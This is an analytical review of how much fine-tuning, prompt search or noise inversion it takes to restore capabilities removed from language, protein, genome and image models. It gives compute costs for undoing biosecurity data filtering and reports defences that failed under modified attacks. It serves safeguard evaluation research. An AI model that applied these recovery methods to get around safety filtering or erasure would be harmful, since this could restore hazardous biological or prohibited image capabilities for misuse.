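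One of their failed experiments supports this suspicion. Hoping to make the filtered models harder to teach, they had another language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the final training mix. The false papers seemed to slow later learning slightly, but they often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. The models couldn't have learned the right answers from false information, so some of the rise must have come from familiarity with the subject's vocabulary or the test format. That familiarity could inflate any fine-tuning curve on these tests, including the curves for the filtered models.

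Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of the right paper but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. So a model that withstands hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning can still use a fact from a few hundred tokens of text in its prompt.

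A filtered model's ability to use abstracts it is given is less worrying when the user already has the right abstract, because they could simply read it. The risk is greater when the model has to find and combine many sources. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

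### Protein models that never saw a virus

Many biological models are open-weight and much smaller than chatbots. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters in strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

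They used four nested filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences)
- proteins from all viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells (0.26%)
- proteins from all viruses (0.88%)
- proteins from all viruses, plus other proteins that closely resemble them (4.8%)

They trained the largest model only with the two broadest filters and with none.

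Each filtered model has an unfiltered twin, so comparing the two isolates the effect of filtering. With the broadest filter, the 3-billion-parameter model assigned about 23% less probability (geometric mean) to the correct hidden letter in viral proteins than its twin did. For the smallest model, the loss was under 1%. Performance on other proteins barely changed at any size. Filtering also made the two largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the three smaller models showed no clear loss.

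Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences for 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it matched its unfiltered counterpart. They usually scored the models every 500 steps, so they report how much fine-tuning each recovery took as an interval between two checkpoints.

The table gives these intervals for models with the broadest filter. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ computing operations. The study assumes that an H100, a common AI processor, runs at 34% of its peak speed and costs $4 an hour, which comes to about $3.30 per exaFLOP. The step counts and the smaller dollar amounts follow from the study's formulas.

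| Parameters | Steps to recover letter prediction | ExaFLOPs | Cost | ExaFLOPs to recover mutation prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 35 million | 500 or fewer | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 1,000–1,500 | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 3,500–4,000 | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 3,000–5,000 | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

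The interval for the largest model is wide because Maiwald and colleagues scored letter prediction at only four of its checkpoints. It still lies well above the interval for the 650-million-parameter model when measured in exaFLOPs. The largest model needed more computing because it uses about four times as many operations per token. The two intervals overlap when measured in steps, so the data don't show that it also needed more fine-tuning text.

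These costs also apply to the slowest group of proteins, which come from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, performance on proteins from most human-infecting viruses and from influenza A had recovered by the first checkpoint, for at most $2. Performance on proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover, or $4 to $6. So the headline figure of just under $80 overstates the cost of recovering performance on the proteins that matter most for safety.

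To check whether fine-tuning had restored the same ability or only the score, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements of mutations. They then compared the models by the correlation between predicted and real effects in viral proteins. The recovered model ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model, while the filtered model ended 0.063 below it. This suggests that fine-tuning had restored the ability itself.

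The same check showed that an attacker can regain some viral capability without any viral data. Training the filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral measurements and 33% on another. Training on the encyclopaedia articles in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, probably because proteins from different organisms share the same chemistry, while an article about a battle, for example, has little to do with virology.

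### Ten thousand steps for fifty dollars

The two studies look quite different in steps and rather similar in computing.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Largest protein model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Fine-tuning steps | about 10,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 790 million–1.3 billion |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.06% | 0.25–0.42% |
| ExaFLOPs | about 13 | 14–24 |
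| Cost of computing | about $50 | $47–79 |
| Authors' description | resistant | fully recovered |

The language model withstood at least twice as many steps of fine-tuning as the protein model, but it was fine-tuned on less than half as many tokens, because each step of the protein attack used eight times as many. The amount of computing that O'Brien and colleagues describe as a sign of resistance is slightly less than the amount Maiwald and colleagues describe as modest.

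Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost at $50 by assuming that the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four fine-tuning runs. A single full run would then take about 10 processor-hours, at $5 an hour. At the protein study's assumed speed, 13 exaFLOPs would also take about 10 hours, which fits this assumption. If the 17 hours were for one run, the cost would be $170 at the same price, which is still small.

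A more serious problem is that the $50 may not cover full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, but this assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resist fine-tuning up to that point. If the models still scored below the unfiltered model when training stopped, the result is censored and $50 is only a lower bound on the cost of full recovery.

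But the bound is so low that the safeguard still offers little protection. Ten times as much computing would cost $500. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

### Does a larger model cost more to restore?

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. "Masking" lets the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them, while "removal" replaces them with a placeholder.

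Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model with token removal: an unfiltered model could have reached the same error on medical text with 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute. For the document filter, the slowdown was about 30-fold. The slowdown measures how much capability the filter removed, not how much effort an attacker would need to restore it.

To measure how much training recovery takes, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with the document filter needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, the one with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with removal needed 13 times as many.

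The document filter's advantage of 1.5 is far smaller than the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The unlearning methods and tests were different, but much of the gap may be because one filter was more thorough. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately removed more than it needed to. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged only 18% of documents as medical, although more than a tenth of the text was medical in 37% of all documents, so their model still trained on enough medical text to learn some medicine.

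The studies agree that filtering removes more capability from larger models, but they seem to disagree about recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows with size.

Much of this disagreement may come from the share's denominator, the number of pretraining tokens. Model size cancels out, so the share is roughly the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the denominator grew about 30-fold from their smallest model to their largest. The share would have fallen even if the number of fine-tuning tokens had grown 20-fold. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so any growth in fine-tuning tokens raises the share.

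In the protein study, the tokens needed for recovery rose two- to fivefold as the model grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If the pretraining text had grown in proportion to the model and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen there too. But more pretraining would probably also have raised the number of tokens needed for recovery. At 650 million parameters, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models kept widening throughout pretraining, and a wider gap presumably takes longer to close.

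An attacker's effort is better measured in total operations than as a share of pretraining compute, and by that measure the protein study shows that effort clearly rises with model size. However, each size was trained only once with each filter, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain. Maiwald and colleagues also tried only one kind of attack, and another may need fewer operations.

### Faster recovery in genome models

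Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, is a less reassuring case. Its developers excluded from training the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes work by Black and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses and partly recovered the capabilities of concern. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so a "partial" recovery could be 20% or 90% of what filtering removed.

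Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports an even quicker result for the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on related viruses, the model had generalised to the type of virus the experimenters were testing. This took less than an hour on one H100, which would cost under $4 at the protein study's price.

The Evo 2 model was thus more than twice as large as the biggest protein model but took less than a tenth of the computing. The trend with size may still hold, because the two studies had different goals. The Evo 2 test concerned one type of virus, while Maiwald and colleagues required performance on the slowest-recovering group of viral proteins to match that of an unfiltered model. The amount of computing needed for recovery is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what had to recover.

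Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models mostly needed sequences from the same viral family and did not readily generalise from other families, which they see as encouraging for data restrictions. The Evo 2 result suggests that such restrictions would have to cover close relatives of a dangerous virus as well as the virus itself.

### The price of data and expertise

These dollar figures cover only the computing for a successful run. They leave out failed runs and the search for good settings, though at $50 a run, 20 attempts would cost only $1,000. They also leave out data and expertise, which are larger omissions.

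For protein models, leaving out the data makes little difference, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Text about dangerous biology is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert input. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to compile. If an attacker spends $20,000 on text and $50 on computing, a curve that measures effort only by computing includes about 0.25% of the total cost.

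Getting good data may therefore be most of the work of attacking a well-filtered language model, whereas undoing unlearning needs almost no special data. Filtering protects the model only while the data are scarce. Once someone compiles and shares a dataset, the next attacker needs only computing power.

The cost of expertise is also hard to estimate. GovAI says that fine-tuning these models has historically taken time and skill, and Maiwald and colleagues accept that some people who could afford the computing would not know how to use it. At $100 an hour, two weeks of a specialist's time would cost $8,000, which is 100 times the computing cost of restoring the largest protein model. AI agents that write and run the code could sharply reduce the cost of expertise even if the safeguard stayed the same.

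O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort put into a dataset affects the attack's success. Their curve shows the effect of training a model for longer on one large, well-matched collection. An attacker with 100 papers instead of 24,453 would get a different curve. Measuring the effect of dataset size would take a series of separate attacks, each using a different number of papers and enough training for its results to level off.

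## What do the curves look like for image models?

Researchers also try to remove capabilities from text-to-image models, such as the ability to produce an artist's style, an object or a celebrity's face, rather than hazardous knowledge. Some of these capabilities come back very quickly. Images can't be scored against an answer key, so the floor and ceiling of a recovery curve depend on how researchers judge what each image shows.

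### How a diffusion model works, and what erasure changes

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to pictures and has a network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the quantity that training makes small:

E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, x, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction of it, z_t is a compressed version of the picture at noise level t, and x is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network removes some of it at each step, and the prompt guides its predictions. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt.

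Concept erasure changes a trained model so that prompts for a concept stop producing it. One method, ESD, fine-tunes the model until its predictions for "Van Gogh" resemble its predictions without a prompt. Another, UCE, uses a formula to rewrite the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, so that, for example, a celebrity's name has the same effect as the words "a person". Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, argue that such methods mostly suppress the concept, separating it from its prompts but leaving the model able to draw it.

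### A hundred queries or ten thousand

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante tested how much the result of a prompt attack depends on its query budget. They used three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast image model, each with a different method (ESD, UCE or TraSCE) applied to remove sexual content. They attacked each version with automated prompt searches limited to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries, using five random seeds for each budget.

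| Erasure method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Highest of five seeds at 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

All three methods would have had a perfect score in a report based on 100 queries, but with 10,000 queries, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against two of them.

The zeros are less surprising than they look. Suppose every query has the same small chance of working, and an attack succeeds if any query works. A success rate of 65% after 10,000 queries then implies a chance of about 1 in 9,500 per query, so an attack with 100 queries would succeed only about 1% of the time. Real searches use the results of failed queries to choose later ones, so the chance isn't constant, but a short test can still easily miss a weakness of this size.

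All three curves were still rising at 10,000 queries, so they don't show where the ceiling is. Three budgets are also too few to fit a curve with four parameters. The spread between seeds widened as the budget grew, partly because runs that all score 0% cannot differ and chance variation is largest near 50%. Mansi and colleagues conclude that a success rate cannot support claims about longer searches and propose a statistical upper bound instead.

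The number of queries is also a poor guide to computing time. On one high-end processor, a search called P4D, which uses the erased model's internal calculations, took 114 minutes. Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use the erased model, took about four seconds. The slower search isn't always more successful. When the erasure method was MACE, P4D succeeded for 50% of prompts about artistic styles and Ring-A-Bell for 7%, but for prompts about celebrities, P4D succeeded for 10% and Ring-A-Bell for 15%.

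### A fine-tuning curve for Van Gogh's style

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly fine-tuning restores Van Gogh's style. They used six methods to erase the style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied low-rank fine-tuning for 100 steps, with one picture per step. They used an automatic classifier to detect the style in pictures made from 200 prompts.

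Their own method, CeFlune, looked best before the attack, with the style appearing in only 1% of pictures. The style appeared in 93.5% after 50 steps and in all of them after 100, the highest figure of the six methods. AdvUnlearn started at 8% and reached only 27.5%. The other four ended between 81.5% and 98.5%, but two of them had barely erased the style to begin with, as UCE started at 56.5% and SPM at 46.5%.

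CeFlune's half-recovery effort was therefore less than 50 steps, and a ranking at zero effort would have put it first instead of last. Five attacks that leave the weights unchanged, tested on six concepts, succeeded against CeFlune 24% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the nine methods compared. A developer who tested only those attacks would not have learned how quickly fine-tuning could restore the capability.

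The attackers trained on pictures in Van Gogh's style generated by the unedited model, so they may have taught the style afresh, and the experiment does not show how much of it was still in the weights. Running the same attack on a reference model that had never seen a Van Gogh would have helped to distinguish new learning from recovery. The attack also trained only some layers of the denoising network, so an erasure method that edits another part of the model could look more resistant than it is.

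### Erased faces that return by accident

Fine-tuning is much less likely to have taught the model the erased concept again when the training pictures show something else. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They chose these pictures at random, as a company might when improving a model, and did the same with everyday objects. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object, averaged over three seeds.

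| Erasure method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image model on portraits of other people can make it draw Jennifer Aniston again after her face was erased. They call this effect concept resurgence. Portraits of other people can't teach a model what she looks like, so her face must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts uses the same reasoning. In one case, after MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough to cause resurgence. Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane.

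They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which some resurgence is inevitable if the changes from fine-tuning overlap at all with the erased concept. Even a small overlap can have a large effect when the concept accounts for little of the variation in the training data.

Fine-tuning on other faces hardly changed the results for UCE, perhaps because it doesn't train the model to undo the link from one name to "a person". Other kinds of effort worked better. The 10,000-query search succeeded against UCE in 65% of cases, and *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning aimed at reviving erased objects restored them in high visual quality for both UCE and ESD.

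The cleanest evidence of this sort comes from image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. They are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare a model that has unlearned some pictures with one that never saw them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then used various methods to make it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. After they fine-tuned it on only the remaining pictures, accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100% for several of the methods. A model retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures stayed at around 50% after the same fine-tuning.

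The floor here is 50%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, because a classifier can recognise many unusual airplanes after training on ordinary ones. Without the reference model, an evaluator might have mistaken a score of 50% for incomplete unlearning. The reference model was already almost perfect on typical airplanes, which left no gap between floor and ceiling for measuring recovery.

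Siddiqui and colleagues also found that resistance was greater when unlearning had moved the weights further from their original values. Adding random noise to every weight and then training on the remaining pictures worked much better than most established methods, but the model lost some accuracy on new pictures.

### Finding the right starting noise

An attacker can also change only the noise from which generation starts, without altering the weights or the prompt. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) took a picture of an erased concept, such as a church, and ran the erased model's generation process backwards to find noise that would lead to that picture. They then ran the model forwards from this noise. They tried nine erasure methods and six concepts, and in every case the models reproduced the pictures well on average. The study's usual standard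 for a good reproduction was a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

They also checked how plausible the noise was as a random starting point. Their measure compares the noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept with the noise recovered from ordinary photographs, and it equals 1 if both are equally far from normal random noise. The highest average for any method and concept was 2.49, whereas their made-up example of successful erasure scored 43. For each of five pictures per concept, they also found at least ten starting points that were some distance apart.

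Such noise shows that erasure has not made the picture impossible to produce, but it is little evidence of how hard the noise is to find without already having the picture. The method needs the weights and the target picture, and someone who has the picture gains nothing by reproducing it. An ordinary user would also be unlikely to find this noise by chance. In one example, random noise had an average unlikelihood score of about 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, while the recovered noise averaged at least 24,400 for both erased and ordinary pictures.

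It is also unclear how much of the result reflects memory of the concept. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them, the erased model could still roughly reproduce the shuffled picture, though with a larger error and from less likely noise. Developers don't train models on shuffled pictures of churches, so inversion must partly measure a general ability to reproduce pictures, and a model trained without any pictures of churches might also score quite well.

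Li, Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring how much effort a useful attack takes. They began with noise recovered from five pictures found online, adjusted each version five times, and chose the best of the 30 images for each prompt. This succeeded for 95% of prompts on models erased with ESD. Starting from random noise instead lowered the rate to 61%, so the pictures were a substantial part of the attacker's resources.

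Two other studies give the erased model help from the unedited one. Their methods are useful for measurement but not as attacks, since anyone with the unedited model could simply use it. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues had the unedited model do the first part of the noise removal and the erased model finish. The dose was the unedited model's share of the steps. In an example with ESD, Van Gogh's style was back when the unedited model did 25% of the steps. However, much of the picture may already be settled by then, so showing what the erased model contributed requires the same test on a model that never learned the style.

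In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern from the unedited model to the erased model's activations. Cats returned for 10% to 81% of prompts, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for random patterns of the same size. Van Gogh's style returned for at most 15%, even with ESD and UCE, where fine-tuning restored it in over 80% of pictures. Shi and colleagues note that a failure to restore a concept applies only to the pattern and strength they tested.

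### A floor and a ceiling that depend on the classifier

Image tests have no fixed guessing rate like the 25% of a four-option test. The floor is the share of pictures in which the automatic classifier sees the concept when it isn't there. If q is the true share of pictures that contain the concept, the measured share is

f + (s − f)·q

where f is the classifier's false-alarm rate and s is the share of real cases it recognises. A curve based on its verdicts therefore starts at f and can't rise above s, even if every picture shows the concept.

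These errors can be large. In Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, a general vision-language model was about 83% accurate for both Disney characters and artistic styles, while a specialised detector for celebrities' faces was 98% accurate. If a judge is wrong 17% of the time both when Mickey Mouse is present and when he is absent, a model that never draws him would score 17% and one that always does would score 83%. A measured 30% would mean a true share of about 20%.

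False alarms are a bigger problem for searches, because each new picture gives the classifier another chance to make one. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false success among 30 pictures is 26%. The floor therefore rises with effort, and a model that has completely lost the concept can produce what looks like a recovery curve. If a search stops at the first picture the classifier accepts, a false-alarm rate of one in 9,500 would give a 65% success rate after 10,000 queries. False alarms probably aren't the main explanation for the UCE results, since the same searches reached only 8% with ESD. But an evaluator could rule them out by running the search on a model that never learned the concept, or by having people check the successes.

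The ceiling isn't 100% either, because unedited models often fail to draw what the prompt describes. In the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, the original model drew the target in 63% of pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Shi and colleagues report rates from 47% for Monet's style to 100% for cats. A score of 40% after an attack would therefore be nearly full recovery for Monet's style, but not for cats.

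The same concept can even have different ceilings in different studies. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 68% for Van Gogh in that study and 100% in the one with the fine-tuning curve, which used other prompts and counted an image as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top ten guesses. So a study should measure its own ceiling, with the same prompts and classifier, and report recovery as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling. This share can exceed 100%. After erasure with ESD, the model produced Seurat's style for 94% of prompts when the pattern was added, compared with 84% for the unedited model.

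### Fitting curves to pictures

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is right or wrong, a picture can resemble a Van Gogh to different degrees. Changing the cut-off for success therefore shifts the whole curve. Shi and colleagues found that some pictures their classifier accepted had only the texture or parts of the concept. Suppose the average picture's resemblance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 after 10 steps of fine-tuning, 0.6 after 30 and 0.9 after 100. The typical picture would first pass a cut-off of 0.5 before step 30 and a cut-off of 0.8 after it.

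An evaluator can fit a separate curve for each of several resemblance cut-offs, or fit the average resemblance directly. Fitting the average requires a different statistical model, because the binomial likelihood applies only to counts of yes-or-no results.

Random variation is also harder to avoid with image models, because each picture depends on its starting noise, whereas the usual scoring of WMDP gives the same result every time. Li, Liu and colleagues used only prompts for which the unedited model had shown the concept in five pictures out of five. With new noise, those prompts produced a tench (a kind of fish) in just 68% of pictures. A prompt with a true success rate of 68% would pass their selection about 15% of the time, so many of the prompts probably passed by chance.

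So a score at zero effort is incomplete without the number of pictures per prompt. After erasure with ESD, Van Gogh's style appeared in 10% of pictures. A user who made ten pictures from the same prompt could have up to a 65% chance of getting the style at least once without any attack. The chance would be lower if a few prompts accounted for most of the successes. Because successes may be concentrated in this way, a bootstrap should keep each prompt's pictures together, as it does with a question's results at different checkpoints.

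Many studies have only one run at each budget, which makes it hard to tell a real dip in the curve from chance. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) tested an attack on two image models from which ESD had erased nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the success rate rose steadily from 12% after 125 optimisation steps to 33% after 500. On a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, it was 21% after 50 steps, 18% after 100, 22% after 150 and 38% after 200. The exact percentages are consistent with a test of 285 prompts. If that was the sample size, the dip from 21% to 18% is about one standard error and could easily be chance. A curve that only rises would fit these results about as well as one that dips, and repeated runs at each budget would be needed to distinguish them.

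## What can be said about effort beyond what was tested?

A test of residual capability has to stop at some budget, so it leaves open whether the score would keep rising if the same attack continued. Someone might also find a better attack that reaches the same score with less effort, which would shift the whole curve to the left. A good statistical fit can help predict how the curve continues, but it gives no information about a better attack, because all the data come from the tested attack.

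### Two curves that agree up to 1,000 steps

Models E and F are invented. Both curves have a floor of 25% and a slope h of 1. Model E has a ceiling of 35% and a half-recovery effort of 2,000 steps, while Model F has a ceiling of 75% and a half-recovery effort of 12,000 steps.

| Fine-tuning steps | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| 500 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.3% | 28.8% |
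| 10,000 | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.8% | 69.6% |

The scores differ by half a percentage point at 1,000 steps, less than the standard error of a 1,273-question test, but by 35 points at 100,000 steps. A forecast made at 1,000 steps would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed ceiling.

If someone then found an attack that needed only a tenth of the effort, Model F would score 47.7% after 1,000 steps instead of 28.8%, and no one could have predicted this from more data on the old attack. Model E would reach only 33.3%, but a new attack could raise its ceiling too. Even a real plateau, like some of those McFadyen and colleagues found for run-time computing, holds only for one way of using the budget.

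### Running the same attack for longer

The surest way to learn how a curve continues is to extend the test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended doubling the number of attack iterations and checking that the attack doesn't become more successful. Models E and F would both fail this check at 1,000 steps, because going to 2,000 would raise their scores to 30.0% and 32.1%.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. Yin and colleagues' strengthened version of RMU would have passed it at 10 examples, since it seemed resistant up to 50, but it failed at 100.

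Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning by continuing the same attack for 3,375 steps. They applied each defence to four open-weight models at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Harmfulness, on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at the start in every run, by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

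The authors conclude that resistance erodes as training continues, but many of these models had little resistance to begin with. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first third of training, as it did in the undefended model. The start of each curve is also hard to interpret because the learning rate was still increasing for the first 337 steps.

One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout the attack. Before the attack, the defended model scored 42.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the defence would withstand a longer attack.

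### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A popular model may receive billions of queries, more than developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the worst outcome across many queries from a much smaller sample.

For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if no answer in the test shows it. They convert p into a score:

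ψ = −log(−log p)

In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should reach the highest score, about one in 500 the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of these frequencies, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent. One query in 10,000 should have a p of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 a p of at least 10⁻¹. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries could expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about 10% of the time.

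The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model. It also assumes that the highest scores follow the straight line, as they would for a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values. The test has to be large enough for its top ten scores to lie on the straight part of the curve.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time.

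The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by no more than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong.

Most of these results use the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, although a model could give the same information in many other words. They do this because sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues did sample answers, and their predictions of whether the highest p would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a more precise way to estimate the probability of a single rare output, which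 could improve the data for such forecasts but not the assumptions behind them.

### A rare kind of query

A later test was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used the method to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

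In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example because its error was large, but they extrapolated only eightfold in it, whereas Jones and colleagues often extrapolated a hundredfold.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to chance variation in the top scores, to curvature where the method assumes a straight line, and to rare kinds of query missing from the test. Suppose one query in 2,000 belongs to an especially effective kind. A test of 500 queries has a 78% chance of containing none of them, while 50,000 later queries would contain about 25. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries, and a better fit would not help.

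One proposal is to fine-tune the model itself so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third. But the training needs examples of the rare queries, so it offers little protection against an attack nobody has thought of.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also break the assumption that users don't adapt. The forecasts are better suited to accidental failures, or to a crowd of people who each try something obvious, than to one person who keeps refining an attack.

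An attacker may also repeat the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts the result of these repeated attempts from a few attempts per request. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution across requests, which is a flexible family of curves over the range 0 to 1.

The success rate after many attempts depends heavily on how much the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will succeed for 63% of requests. If the chances instead follow a widely spread Beta distribution with the same average (α = 0.2 and β = 19.8), 100 attempts will succeed for about 30% of requests and 10,000 attempts for about 71%.

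A Beta distribution never assigns a share of the requests a success probability of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as effort increases. The distribution therefore can't represent a model that has completely lost some of the answers, which is what a developer means by removal.

### Claims of durability that did not last

Research on tamper resistance shows how much a change of method can matter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. The researchers tested the defence with up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and scores on hazardous knowledge stayed near chance after nearly all of them. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with thousands of steps.

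Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less resistant to attacks that train only a few parameters, and to some learning rates unlike those in the simulations. Qi and colleagues later overturned the conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise, by making small changes to the attacks. According to Zloczower and colleagues, those changes included a different learning-rate schedule and different data. None of these changes requires more training steps.

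According to a review by Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their own defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams test the defences, even the best withstand only several hundred steps. The difference in units exaggerates the gap, since 10,000 examples at 32 per step make only about 313 steps. But Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, and a drop from that to several hundred is roughly tenfold.

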